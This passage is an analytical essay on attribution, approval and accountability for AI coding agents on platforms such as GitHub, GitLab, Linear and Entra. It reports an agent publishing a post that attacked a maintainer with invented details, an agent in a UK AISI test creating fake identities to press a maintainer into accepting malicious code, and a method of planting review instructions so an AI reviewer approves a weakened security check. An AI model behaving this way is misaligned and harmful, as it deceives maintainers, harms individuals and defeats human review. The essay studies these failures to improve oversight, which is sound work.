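South and colleagues considered putting the instruction itself into the permissions and concluded that natural language isn't reliable enough to be the only control. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places, and an attacker can try to change how a model interprets it.

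Payments offer a partial model. South describes a Google protocol in which a user's instruction to a shopping agent becomes a signed record, and her approval of a particular purchase becomes another. The agent can create the second record itself if the purchase exactly meets conditions she set earlier. A code host could similarly attach Dana's signed request to the agent's session, so a reviewer could compare what she asked for with what the agent did.

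Checking whether an agent followed its instructions is easier for purchases than for code. Software can check whether a ticket cost less than the limit, but it has no comparable check for "fix the bug." A signed copy of that request wouldn't show whether deleting a test was a reasonable way to carry it out, so someone still has to read the change.

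## Authorship and approval

When the agent's fix for Dana's bug reaches the code host, it has several names attached. Some are stored in the commit, the saved change that Git (the program GitHub and GitLab are both built on) adds to the project's history. The platform adds another when somebody opens the pull request. These names can all differ, and a reader could take any of them as the name of whoever wrote the code.

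| Field | Where the name comes from | What it is supposed to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Git author | Settings on the machine that makes the commit | Who wrote the change |
| Git committer | The same settings | Who recorded the change in its present form, for example after moving it to another branch |
| Co-author line | Text in the commit message | Who else contributed |
| Signature | A private key | The key's holder made this commit, and nobody has altered it since |
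| Pull request author | The account that opened the pull request | Who proposed the change |

A platform can check a signature, and it can identify which account opened a pull request because that account had to authenticate. But the author, committer and co-author fields are only text, so Dana could enter a colleague's name and email address in Git's settings, and her next commit would appear to be the colleague's.

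safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes how a developer forged a commit from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, in June 2025. The developer copied the identity on one of Copilot's real commits and used it for a new one, which GitHub then displayed as Copilot's. The forgery lacked the green "Verified" badge that GitHub gives to signed commits, but Copilot didn't sign its work at the time, so its real commits had no badge either. The developer's organization required signatures, and the developer had to turn that rule off before accepting anything from the agent.

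### What Copilot's commits record

Copilot has signed all its commits since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, a badge now shows that a commit came from the agent, and the agent can work in repositories that require signatures. Copilot is the Git author, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. The commit message also links to the session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can see these sessions by default.

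The signature also makes the co-author line more reliable. Anyone can type that line into an unsigned commit, so it proves nothing there. A Git signature covers the whole commit, including its message, and GitHub's service both writes Copilot's commit message and records who started the task. If Copilot's signed commit names Dana as co-author, she or somebody using her account almost certainly asked for the work.

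"Co-author" is an odd word for Dana's role, since she may have typed one sentence and never seen the code. GitHub in effect uses the co-author line to record who requested the work, and it bills Copilot's reviews of such pull requests to the co-author first. Claude Code instead makes commits under the person's name and adds Claude as co-author. Someone reading a project's history therefore needs to know which tool made a commit to tell whether the co-author is the person who asked for the code or the software that wrote it.

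### Copilot as an uninvited co-author

In the spring of 2026, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, began adding Copilot as a co-author to its users' commits. The feature had been off by default in March. On April 16 a change turned it on for everyone, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. The editor then credited Copilot even when it had generated no code or the user had disabled AI features.

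One developer complained that the line didn't show up right away, so he could appear to be using an AI tool his employer hadn't approved. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologized for turning the feature on without enough testing. He explained that some customers expect the editor to label AI-generated code and that many similar tools do so. Microsoft turned the feature off by default again.

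Nobody defended the false credits, but developers disagree about accurate ones. Clermont (2026), in *Keep Claude Code out of your commit messages for good*, explains that he reviews all the code he submits and takes full responsibility for it, so he doesn't want Claude's name on his commits. He recommends a setting that removes the credit. He notes that when developers only instruct the model to leave it out, it often reappears a few hours into a session.

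The best argument against listing an agent as an author is that authorship involves duties as well as credit. An author can explain the code next year, fix it when it breaks, and promise that the project has the right to use it, but an agent can't do any of these things. Listing an agent beside human authors may suggest that they share the responsibility with it.

The argument is a reason to doubt that "author" is the right label for an agent, but not a reason to leave the agent's part unrecorded. A reviewer may well read a change differently if she knows that its submitter didn't write it, because she can't assume that anyone has thought through each line. Clermont's practice doesn't give her that information. It works for colleagues who know how carefully he reads, but most contributors to a large project don't know this about one another.

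### Linux and the "Assisted-by" tag

The developers of the Linux operating system kernel tried a label that disclosed the use of AI tools without calling them authors. Every contribution to Linux carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbade agents to add this line, since only a human can legally certify this, and held the human submitter fully responsible. It asked contributors to name the agent and model in a separate "Assisted-by" tag.

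The tag lasted less than a year in its original form. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) submitted a patch to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming particular models gave their makers free advertising and was of little use to developers. Replying on the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for collecting the names. The project could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a model on copyright grounds, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He didn't vouch that either use would ever prove useful. The project adopted the shorter tag, which supports neither use because it omits the model's name.

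The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that contributors didn't follow it consistently and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in reply that another kernel document would still ask contributors to disclose their tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches he handled. But Hildenbrand (2026) found it only slightly helpful, because he couldn't tell whether contributors who omitted it had used AI, or how those who included it had used AI. Ryabitsev (2026) had a partial answer, having found it easy to teach an agent to list its contributions, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

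By October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) had reported that about 10% of 18,533 commits in the coming version carried the tag, although developers believed that far more had involved AI. A missing tag was therefore very weak evidence that a commit had been made without AI. For example, if half of all commits had involved AI, then 40 of every 90 untagged commits would have involved it.

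At a summit in Prague on October 8, the maintainers agreed to remove the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal. Pinchart still argued that a project should state what it expects even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that contributors should understand their code and that rules against particular tools were stupid. He asked sarcastically whether the project should ban compilers too. This is a good argument against banning tools, but the tag had not banned any.

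By November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution, but it kept the rule that only humans sign off. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to an account of the summit quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), and the suggested place to explain this is now the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers then have the information when they need it, but it stays out of the commit history. *Corporate Linux* opposes the change, arguing that when serious defects appear later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them.

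Linux had to rely on contributors to disclose AI use because they work on their own machines and send in finished patches. GitHub runs the Copilot agent, so it can label every commit itself. A platform that hosts an agent should label the agent's commits automatically. When the platform doesn't host the agent, a label typed by the contributor is still useful, as long as nobody treats a missing label as evidence that a person wrote the code.

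### Should Dana's approval count?

Suppose the company requires one approval before a change enters the main branch, and Copilot has written the fix Dana asked for. The names now affect whether the platform will merge it. If Copilot is the author, Dana looks like an ordinary colleague who could review it. The case against counting her approval runs as follows:

1. The rule exists to get two independent human judgments on a change, one from whoever makes it and one from whoever approves it.
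2. Dana isn't independent of work she commissioned. She chose the goal, may have steered the agent along the way, and wants the bug closed.
3. The agent doesn't add a second person's judgment, because it was carrying out her instructions.
4. So if Dana approves the change, only one person has judged it, and the rule needs somebody else.

Because Dana wrote none of the code, she may spot mistakes in it that its author would miss. She is less likely to catch a mistake in her request, because if she has misunderstood the bug, she will probably judge the fix by the same misunderstanding.

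Dana's approval of the agent's work does not protect against fraud. She, or anyone who had stolen her login, could tell the agent to weaken a security check and then approve the result. Companies separate duties largely to stop one person from doing this alone, whether or not that person typed the code.

Managers are a harder case for the argument. A team lead who assigns a bug to Omar often reviews his fix, and few people would call that self-approval, although the lead commissioned the work. But Omar has also judged the change. He can question the task, refuse it or tell somebody else about it, so a bad change would need both people to go along with it. A model may also refuse, but Dana can reword the request or start a new session, and her colleagues may never learn of the refusal. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise.

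A developer who works alone has nobody else to approve changes, so she can leave approvals optional and decide how carefully to review the agent's work. If a client requires two people to check every change, she has to find another person. The software would accept her own approval of the agent's work, but relying on it would mislead the client, because only one person would have checked the change.

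Being a requester can also be a matter of degree. Suppose Mei reviews Copilot's fix, dislikes part of it, and tells the agent in a comment to rewrite that part. Reviewers often suggest small corrections and then approve, and disqualifying them for that would be tiresome. But if the agent rewrites half the change on her instructions, she has requested that half, and somebody else should approve it.

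### How GitHub and GitLab exclude the requester

Both platforms accept the argument's conclusion, but they put different names in the author field.

| | GitHub's Copilot agent | GitLab's composite identity |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request author | Copilot | Dana |
| Git author | Copilot | The agent's service account |
| Dana's place in the commit | Co-author | Committer |
| What stops her approval from counting | A rule for Copilot's pull requests | The ordinary ban on approving one's own merge request |

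GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". An earlier version was more precise, applying the rule to the person who had asked Copilot for the pull request. That person can still approve it, but someone else must too.

GitHub can apply this rule because it knows who gave Copilot the task. Its guide doesn't extend the rule to other companies' agents. If Dana's company runs a different agent as a GitHub App, GitHub can't distinguish her approval from any other colleague's, because the agent's token doesn't identify her. If the agent had used her account, GitHub would have listed her as the author and refused her approval. So a company that gives its agent a separate account, which is good practice in most other respects, can unknowingly let people approve work they assigned to the agent.

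GitLab avoids this by keeping the person as the merge request's author. Its developer guide explains that if the service account were the author, the person who started the agent could approve the result. By default, GitLab doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests, so the existing rule prevents Dana from approving the agent's work without a special rule for agents.

GitLab projects can also turn on a setting that stops anyone who committed to a merge request from approving it. GitLab enforces this by comparing the approver's email address with the one in the committer field. So when an agent pushes a commit through Git at a person's request, GitLab records that person as the committer and the service account as the author. If Omar opened the merge request and Mei had the agent rewrite half of it, the ban on approval by the merge request's author would exclude only Omar, but the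 committer setting would exclude Mei too.

The committer rule is off by default, and it has gaps even when enabled. When GitLab signs commits made through its website or API, it may replace the committer with its own identity, and the check then falls back on the Git author's email. If that address belongs to the service account, the check won't identify the person who requested the work. When an agent starts work on a schedule, without a human request, the service account is both author and committer, so checking either field would not stop whoever set up the schedule from approving the agent's work.

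GitLab's approach lists Dana as the author of a merge request even though she may not have written any of it, and colleagues have to look at the commits to see the agent's name. GitHub's author field is more accurate, but its protection depends on a separate rule that covers only one agent. A platform could avoid both problems by storing the requester in a separate field and excluding the requester, the author and the committers from the required approvals. The approval rule would then work without a misleading name in any field.

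GitLab is also changing whose name appears on an agent's notes, which include its comments and the automatic messages that a session has started or failed. When two experimental switches are on, GitLab stores these notes under the name of the person who started the session. This is harder to justify than naming that person on the merge request, which stops them from approving their own work. Colleagues mostly read a comment as its author's view. If the agent comments that a failing test is harmless and the comment appears under Dana's name, Omar will reasonably assume that she looked into it. GitLab would need to mark such notes clearly as the agent's work.

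### Letting Copilot approve

If Dana's approval doesn't count, perhaps another AI's should. Copilot also reviews code, but according to GitHub it normally leaves comments, which don't count toward the required approvals. In September 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option to let its reviews count.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes a feature in public preview. Every Copilot review now states whether the change looks ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't affect merging. If an administrator turns on approvals, which are off by default, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward merging. A company can control this setting for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository, and a repository's administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

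With the option on, Copilot's approval satisfies the approval rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's guide to Copilot code review. The guide advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, but the rule no longer requires one.

The option also fits poorly with the rule about requesters. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can automatically give a full review to pull requests written by its own agent. GitHub's documentation on approvals lists no exception for these pull requests. Going by that documentation, a repository that requires one approval would disregard Dana's approval of the fix and accept Copilot's. She could ask for a change, have one part of Copilot write it and another approve it, and merge it without anyone else seeing it.

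Two agents from one company may also share blind spots, and whoever writes a change has some influence over how Copilot reviews it. Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the change, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. A hijacked agent could therefore add an instruction telling Copilot that the weakened security check is intentional. Copilot also doesn't review some kinds of file, including those that list the outside software a project depends on. Attackers have good reason to tamper with those lists. An administrator who turns approvals on should exclude both instruction files and dependency files from what Copilot may approve.

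The case for accepting an AI's approval is that an AI reviewer is available at any hour and doesn't get bored during a long review, while a person may approve a change after only a glance. When a change only corrects a typo in the documentation, waiting a day for human approval has little value, and a company could sensibly decide that Copilot's review is enough.

### How much review agents' work gets

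The quality of the human alternative depends on how people treat agents' pull requests. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools, from first commit to merge or closure. Most date from April to September 2025, and OpenAI's tools account for 70%. For each pull request, the study recorded which account made the first commit and which merged the result, and classified both as human or agent.

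Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People did nearly all the merging with every tool. Only 54 merges, or 0.24%, came from an account that the study classified as an agent, usually a general automation bot. In 33 of those, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat them as an upper limit on merges that an agent decided by itself, since a person may have set up the automation in advance.

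But the study identifies agents by GitHub's account type and by words such as "bot" or "claude" in the account's name, so it counts an agent that works through a person's login as a person. It would have counted every merge that an agent session made through the technical lead's login at Bashi AI as human, so 21 can't be an upper limit. The same problem affects the split between tools. Claude Code normally commits under its user's name, so the finding that people start its pull requests may mostly reflect whose name the tool uses. Chung and Hassan found the same split within 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool. That fits their view that the tools differ in who takes the initiative, but it fits this explanation equally well.

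About 76% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went straight to merging with no recorded review, whereas 90% of Copilot's had one. Part of that gap reflects the projects that chose each tool, and some projects may not have required reviews. When there was a review, the logs didn't show whether it was a thorough reading or a thirty-second "looks good to me". For many of these changes, an AI review would have been the only review, which is a good reason to run one but not to count it as a second person's review.

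### Reserving an approval for people

A company could require every change to pass Copilot's review, as it would an automated test, and also to get a person's approval. For files where it thinks one person is enough, it can lower the required number of human approvals in its rules, so that anyone reading them can see the decision.

GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a more flexible alternative to requiring approval from a code owner. Administrators can require a set number of approvals from named teams for particular files and folders, with exceptions. If the security team has only human members, Dana's company can let Copilot approve changes to the documentation and require approval from a member of that team for any change that affects passwords or payments.

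As with any rule that checks accounts, this works only if no agent uses a security engineer's login.

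## Who answers for an agent's actions

Reviewers won't catch every bad change, and agents also do plenty of work that nobody reviews, such as sorting tickets. When something goes wrong, a company has to find out who did it (attribution), who allowed it (authorization), and who must explain it and bear the consequences (accountability). With an agent, these can be three different parties.

Teams that use Linear can write triage rules, which sort new issues (tickets) as they arrive. Suppose that in March, Omar writes a rule that delegates every new payments bug to a coding agent. Linear separately assigns these bugs to whoever is on call. At 3 a.m. one day in November, a customer reports that her payments are failing. Linear assigns the issue to Mei, who is on call but asleep, and delegates it to the agent. The agent mistakes the report for a duplicate and closes it, and the payments keep failing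 until noon.

The agent closed the issue as Omar's rule allowed, but Mei has to answer for it. According to Linear's *Assign and delegate issues*, the assignee remains responsible for work that an agent does on the issue. If the agent comes from another company, Linear also runs the agent's session under the identity of the teammate whom Linear automatically assigned. Mei may have connected her account to the agent months ago, but she made no decision about this issue. Oddly, a basic triage rule wouldn't have used her identity if she had assigned the issue to herself, because the rule counts only automatic assignments.

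### Assigned to a person, delegated to an agent

Mei's case is an awkward result of a sensible design. When Linear first let agents join a workspace as users, people could assign issues to them as they would to a colleague. Senthil Nathan recalls in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* that an agent would sometimes have dozens of issues and "no clear sense of who was behind them". Anyone who disagreed with the agent's work didn't know whom to talk to.

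In Linear, only a person can be an issue's assignee, and an agent can only be its delegate. If Dana delegates a bug to an agent, she stays on the issue as the assignee and the agent appears below her. The issue remains in her personal list, she gets a notification when it changes, and its history shows who assigned and delegated it. Linear also considered giving the agent a sub-issue under the person's issue, but sub-issues have their own status and owner, and Linear wanted a closer connection between the two.

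Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* state that "An agent cannot be held accountable." By this reasoning, responsibility passes to a human colleague along with the task, but not to an agent. When Linear launched delegation in July 2025, its *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* announced that "Assignment now reflects accountability." The guidelines also call for agents to identify themselves clearly, and Linear marks them with a badge in its menus.

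That is true when Dana delegates her own issue, since she knows about the task and expects to check the result. It is much less true when a rule fills in both names. Linear's record then shows whom to call, but someone reading it later could easily assume that Mei had taken on the work. A platform could avoid this by asking the assignee to accept the issue before the agent starts, or by showing the rule's author beside the assignee's name. Waiting for acceptance would delay overnight work, which is often the reason for having such a rule, while showing the rule's author has almost no drawbacks.

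### Sponsors and account owners

Linear names a person for each issue, while Microsoft Entra requires sponsors who answer for the agent itself. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes sponsors as business owners accountable for the agent's purpose, decisions about how long it stays in use, and reviews of its access. Entra also has optional owners, who look after the technical side. Unlike sponsors, owners can change how the agent authenticates, but both can disable it.

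Microsoft tells administrators that without assigned sponsors and owners, nobody is accountable when an agent builds up too many permissions or behaves strangely during a security incident. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically passes the role to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The agent therefore always has a sponsor, but the manager may not know the agent exists. Requiring the manager to acknowledge a notice, and suspending the agent if they don't, would be a better test of whether anyone is still in charge.

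GitHub assigns responsibility through its contract with users. Under its terms of service effective April 27, 2026, only a human can create an account, but that person may set up a machine account for automated tasks. The person accepts the terms for the machine account, provides a valid email address and is responsible for what the account does. Several people may direct the machine, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

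This wording covers an agent with its own user account fairly well. If Dana's company runs an agent that way and Omar gives it a bad instruction, GitHub holds the account's owner responsible, not Omar. The terms also cover an agent that borrows a person's login, because users answer for all activity under their accounts. But users make these promises to GitHub, and a stranger who has a problem with a machine account may not be able to find out who is responsible for it. A real name is optional for a free personal account, and GitHub's definition of a machine account doesn't require the profile to show the owner's name.

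### Why name a person at all?

The case for always naming a person starts with a practical need. When an agent does something harmful, or just baffling, somebody has to explain it, repair any damage and decide whether the agent should keep running.

The next premise is that an agent can't answer for its own actions. It can produce an explanation, but it can't bear the consequences, and its promise to be more careful may not carry over to the next session. People must therefore answer for what the agent does.

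The third premise is that a duty shared by everyone involved tends to go undone. Omar only wrote a rule, an administrator only gave the agent access, and Mei was asleep. Each could honestly believe the problem was someone else's responsibility.

Finally, a named person should answer for each agent from the day it starts work. If that person is chosen only after something goes wrong, nobody will have had a particular reason to watch the agent beforehand, and everyone will have an incentive to blame someone else.

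The first two premises seem hard to dispute. The third is a generalization about how people behave, and Senthil Nathan's account supports it only with Linear's own experience. Some teams share duties well, for instance with a rota for answering urgent calls. The last premise shows that a company should designate somebody in advance, but that could be a team or a rota. The argument therefore makes a strong case for a contact who is reachable and knows about the role, and a somewhat weaker one for a single individual.

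### The moral crumple zone

Naming an individual can also be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which the public blamed a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

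One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

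Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to blaming them alone, because other people had shaped what they could know and do. Designers had left the gauge out of the control room. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

A sponsor could easily end up in the same position. Suppose Mei is the named sponsor of an agent that another team configured, whose model the vendor replaced last week, and whose logs she has no permission to read. If the agent deletes a customer's files, an investigator will find her name in the sponsor field. The company can then report that it has identified the responsible person, and the people who chose the agent's permissions may never have to explain themselves. Making the field required increases this risk, because somebody has to be named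 and a junior employee is less able to refuse.

A sponsor who must answer for an agent's actions should be able to inspect what it has done, narrow what it can access, and stop it. She needs the first power to explain what the agent did and the other two to intervene. If the company won't give her these powers, it should choose a sponsor who already has them.

In Entra, a sponsor can disable the agent and takes part in decisions about its access. But Microsoft keeps sponsorship separate from Entra's administrator roles, so a company may have to give the sponsor access to the agent's records. The owner manages the agent's credentials and configuration, and could be a different person or even another piece of software. If the agent fails because of a careless configuration, the owner should have to explain it, even though the sponsor's title includes "accountable".

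Sponsors also need time to use these powers. A manager who inherits forty agents from departing employees can't watch them all closely enough to know which one to stop. A company could limit how many agents one person sponsors, and it should judge sponsors by what they could reasonably have done. For example, it can fairly ask Mei why she left an agent running after three complaints, but not why the agent misread one ticket while she slept.

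### When the organization should answer

Accountability includes explaining an action and paying for any damage it causes, and different parties can do each. Dana's colleagues need an individual's name so they can ask that person about the action. A customer who has lost money needs to deal with the company, which chose to use the agent, earns money from it and can pay for the damage. Giving the customer Dana's name would add little and would expose her to complaints about decisions she may not have made.

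The organization should also answer for a failure caused by a decision that no sponsor could change. If the company gave every agent access to customer records to avoid setting permissions one by one, the same failure could have happened with any sponsor's agent. Sometimes the cause lies with the vendor or the model's developer. A sponsor can report that a new model ignores instructions and stop using it, but she can't fix it.

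It is less clear who should answer for an agent that serves a whole department. Entra lets some kinds of group act as sponsors, and in May Microsoft (2026) was planning to support more kinds. A group sponsor stays in place when a member goes on vacation or resigns, but it brings back the problem of members leaving the job to each other. A group works best as the standing sponsor if one member is on duty at any given time, and the platform should show who that is.

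Under GitHub's terms, the owner of an organization account is responsible for everything done through it. In a company with hundreds of repositories, the employee who holds that role may know nothing about most of the agents using the account. The terms define "you" to include companies as well as individuals, so GitHub can hold the company responsible, which seems the fairer reading.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

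All of this assumes that somebody knows which company or person runs the agent, but on a public code host often nobody does. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library maintained by volunteers (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer.

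In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he closed the agent's pull request because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It had researched his past contributions and personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It later apologized but kept opening pull requests in other projects.

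Shambaugh observed that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but in practice there was no way to find out whose computer it was running on. He asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary.

The operator did so anonymously. In a later post, Shambaugh reported that the operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator also said they had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up, and kept the agent running for six more days.

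Outsiders cannot check this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and although he was careful, he was also the target. Even attribution is therefore uncertain in this case, although GitHub's record clearly shows which account opened the pull request.

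If the profile had listed the operator's name or a working contact address, Shambaugh could have complained within minutes. An operator with a reputation at stake might also have read the posts before they went up. But disclosure would not have stopped a post that nobody reviewed. A complaint might not have ended the matter either, because the operator already knew about the angry reaction and responded by telling the agent to "act more professional". So someone other than the operator also needs to be able to stop an agent.

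Making the operator's name public would also have had a drawback. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. A contact address that hid the operator's legal name would have given Shambaugh most of what he needed, and GitHub could have kept the name on file in case of a lawsuit.

### Fake accounts in a government test

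In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was evaluating several models on a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

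AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and ended the test within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted.

The fake accounts made one agent look like several people who agreed with one another. If each had carried a label naming AISI as its operator, the maintainer would have seen that they all had the same source and could have called AISI. But AISI didn't know the accounts existed, so a registration system that relies on operators to label their accounts would have missed them. An agent willing to invent people could also have named a false operator. To catch accounts like these, a platform has to check who is signing up or detect when several accounts behave as if one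 user controls them.

The operator also has to monitor its own agents. Several AI developers had disclosed similar incidents that summer, with different technical causes. Ciaran Martin, founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of those incidents in Scientific American, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

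This is also a good example of an organization answering for its agent. AISI published an account of what happened under its own name and listed its own decisions, including the open internet access, among the causes. It could have named whoever started the test that day, but that employee hadn't set the policy on internet access and may have had little chance to notice the problem.

### Registering operators, or banning agents

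Wikipedia has dealt with automated editors for more than twenty years. Under the English edition's bot policy, a bot's operator is responsible for its edits and has to respond to questions about them. Before running the bot, the operator describes its task in a public request. A group of experienced volunteers reviews the request and usually asks for a short trial. A substantially new task normally needs a new request. The bot edits from its own account, which identifies the operator, and administrators can block a malfunctioning bot without waiting for the operator.

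The named operator is usually identified by a Wikipedia username, not a legal name. This works because operators tend to be established editors who care about their standing, and because other editors mostly need someone who will respond and fix mistakes. A similar rule at matplotlib would have given Shambaugh an account to complain to while letting the operator stay pseudonymous.

Approving an agent's task in advance would be harder. A typical Wikipedia bot does something narrow, such as repairing one kind of broken link, so reviewers can judge it from a description and a small trial. MJ Rathbun's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work, and no short trial would have shown how the agent would respond to its first rejection. Reviewers could have refused the request, or approved the code changes but not the blog. But they couldn't have made the operator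 apply, and an unregistered agent can pass for an ordinary user until somebody becomes suspicious.

Other communities ban agents outright. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, hosts a group that works on digital credentials. In April 2026, after an agent had been answering messages across the group's mailing list, the chairs reminded members that only humans may post. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the reason is that every message should be attributable to an individual. One member had asked the agent by email to unsubscribe. It replied that it had, but the chairs had to remove it themselves.

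A ban suits a mailing list, where the point is to hear what people think. It is simple to explain, but it doesn't settle how much AI help a person may use. The same chairs were still discussing this, partly because some members who speak English as a second language find the tools useful. Code hosts are unlikely to ban agents, since they now sell their own.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to deployers, the people or bodies that use an AI system under their authority, but its main rules for them cover only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of these systems must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety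 or fundamental rights at risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The wording on oversight is close to the reply to Elish, because it requires the company to equip the overseer as well as name one. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organizational chart and assume this is enough.

These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that fixes bugs will usually fall outside both groups, but one that ranks job applicants may not. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Act's transparency duties have generally applied since August 2, 2026. Among other things, they require providers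 to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A maintainer would then know that an AI had opened a pull request, but not who was running it.

VDE, a German technology association, points out that the Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist who runs an agent like MJ Rathbun might therefore have no deployer duties.

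California, by contrast, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from using the defense that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. Other defenses remain, including arguments about whether the defendant caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

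The section doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and it doesn't specify whether the user, the company or the developer is responsible. If Shambaugh had sued in California, the operator could not have used the defense that the agent wrote the post on its own, but could still have argued that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. Shambaugh would also have needed to find out whom to sue, and the law doesn't require platforms to keep that information.

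## What an audit can establish

Someone harmed by an agent can find the right person to complain to, or to sue, only if the platform or the operator kept suitable records. A company that wants to know what its own agent did depends on the same records. Imagine that Dana's company discovers that a pull request from last month removed the limit on refunds. An investigator would want to know:

- which account made the change
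- which agent, if any, was using that account
- which session the change came from
- who asked for the work
- what permission allowed it
- who decided that the change was acceptable
- why the agent made it

The code host checks the account and its permissions, so it can record both. The host can record the agent, the session and the requester only if the credential or the operator identifies them. It can record the click or command that follows a decision, but not the decision itself.

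### What GitHub, GitLab and Entra log

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the fields GitHub records when an agent acts. The "actor_is_agent" field marks the actor as an AI agent, "agent_session_id" identifies the session, and "user" names the person who initiated the event. If Copilot made the refund change, a single entry could identify Copilot, the session and Dana. Only enterprise account owners can use this feature, which has the same 180-day limit as an organization's log. GitHub tells them to filter the log for Copilot as the actor, but that search would miss an agent using Dana's login.

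To find out what Dana typed, the investigator needs the session data, which GitHub provides separately. It includes prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agent, its command-line tool and its extensions for code editors, so it also covers sessions on employees' own machines. Once an administrator turns the feature on, the company can stream the data continuously to its own logging system or request the last 48 hours through an API. According to GitHub, streaming is still in public preview, is available only on certain enterprise plans, and shortens very long prompts and responses to keep each record under 1 MB.

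The 48-hour limit would matter in the refund case. After a month, the audit log would still contain the session's identifier, but the API would no longer return the session's prompts, so the company would have them only if it had already been streaming them. Matching the streamed prompts to the session could also take some work, because the fields GitHub lists for a streamed record include the user, the time and a request identifier, but no separate field for the session.

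Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit events have named both the agent and the user it acts for when the agent uses a composite identity. GitLab attributes the event to the service account, and the author's name appears as "coding-agent on behalf of @dana". It also stores Dana's name, username and user number in separate fields, which it passes on to outside logging systems. If Dana asks an agent to review a merge request, the event for her asking names only her, because she made the request herself. Composite identity requires a Premium or Ultimate license. GitLab warns that when several AI features share one service account, the same user can appear to have both created and reviewed a merge request.

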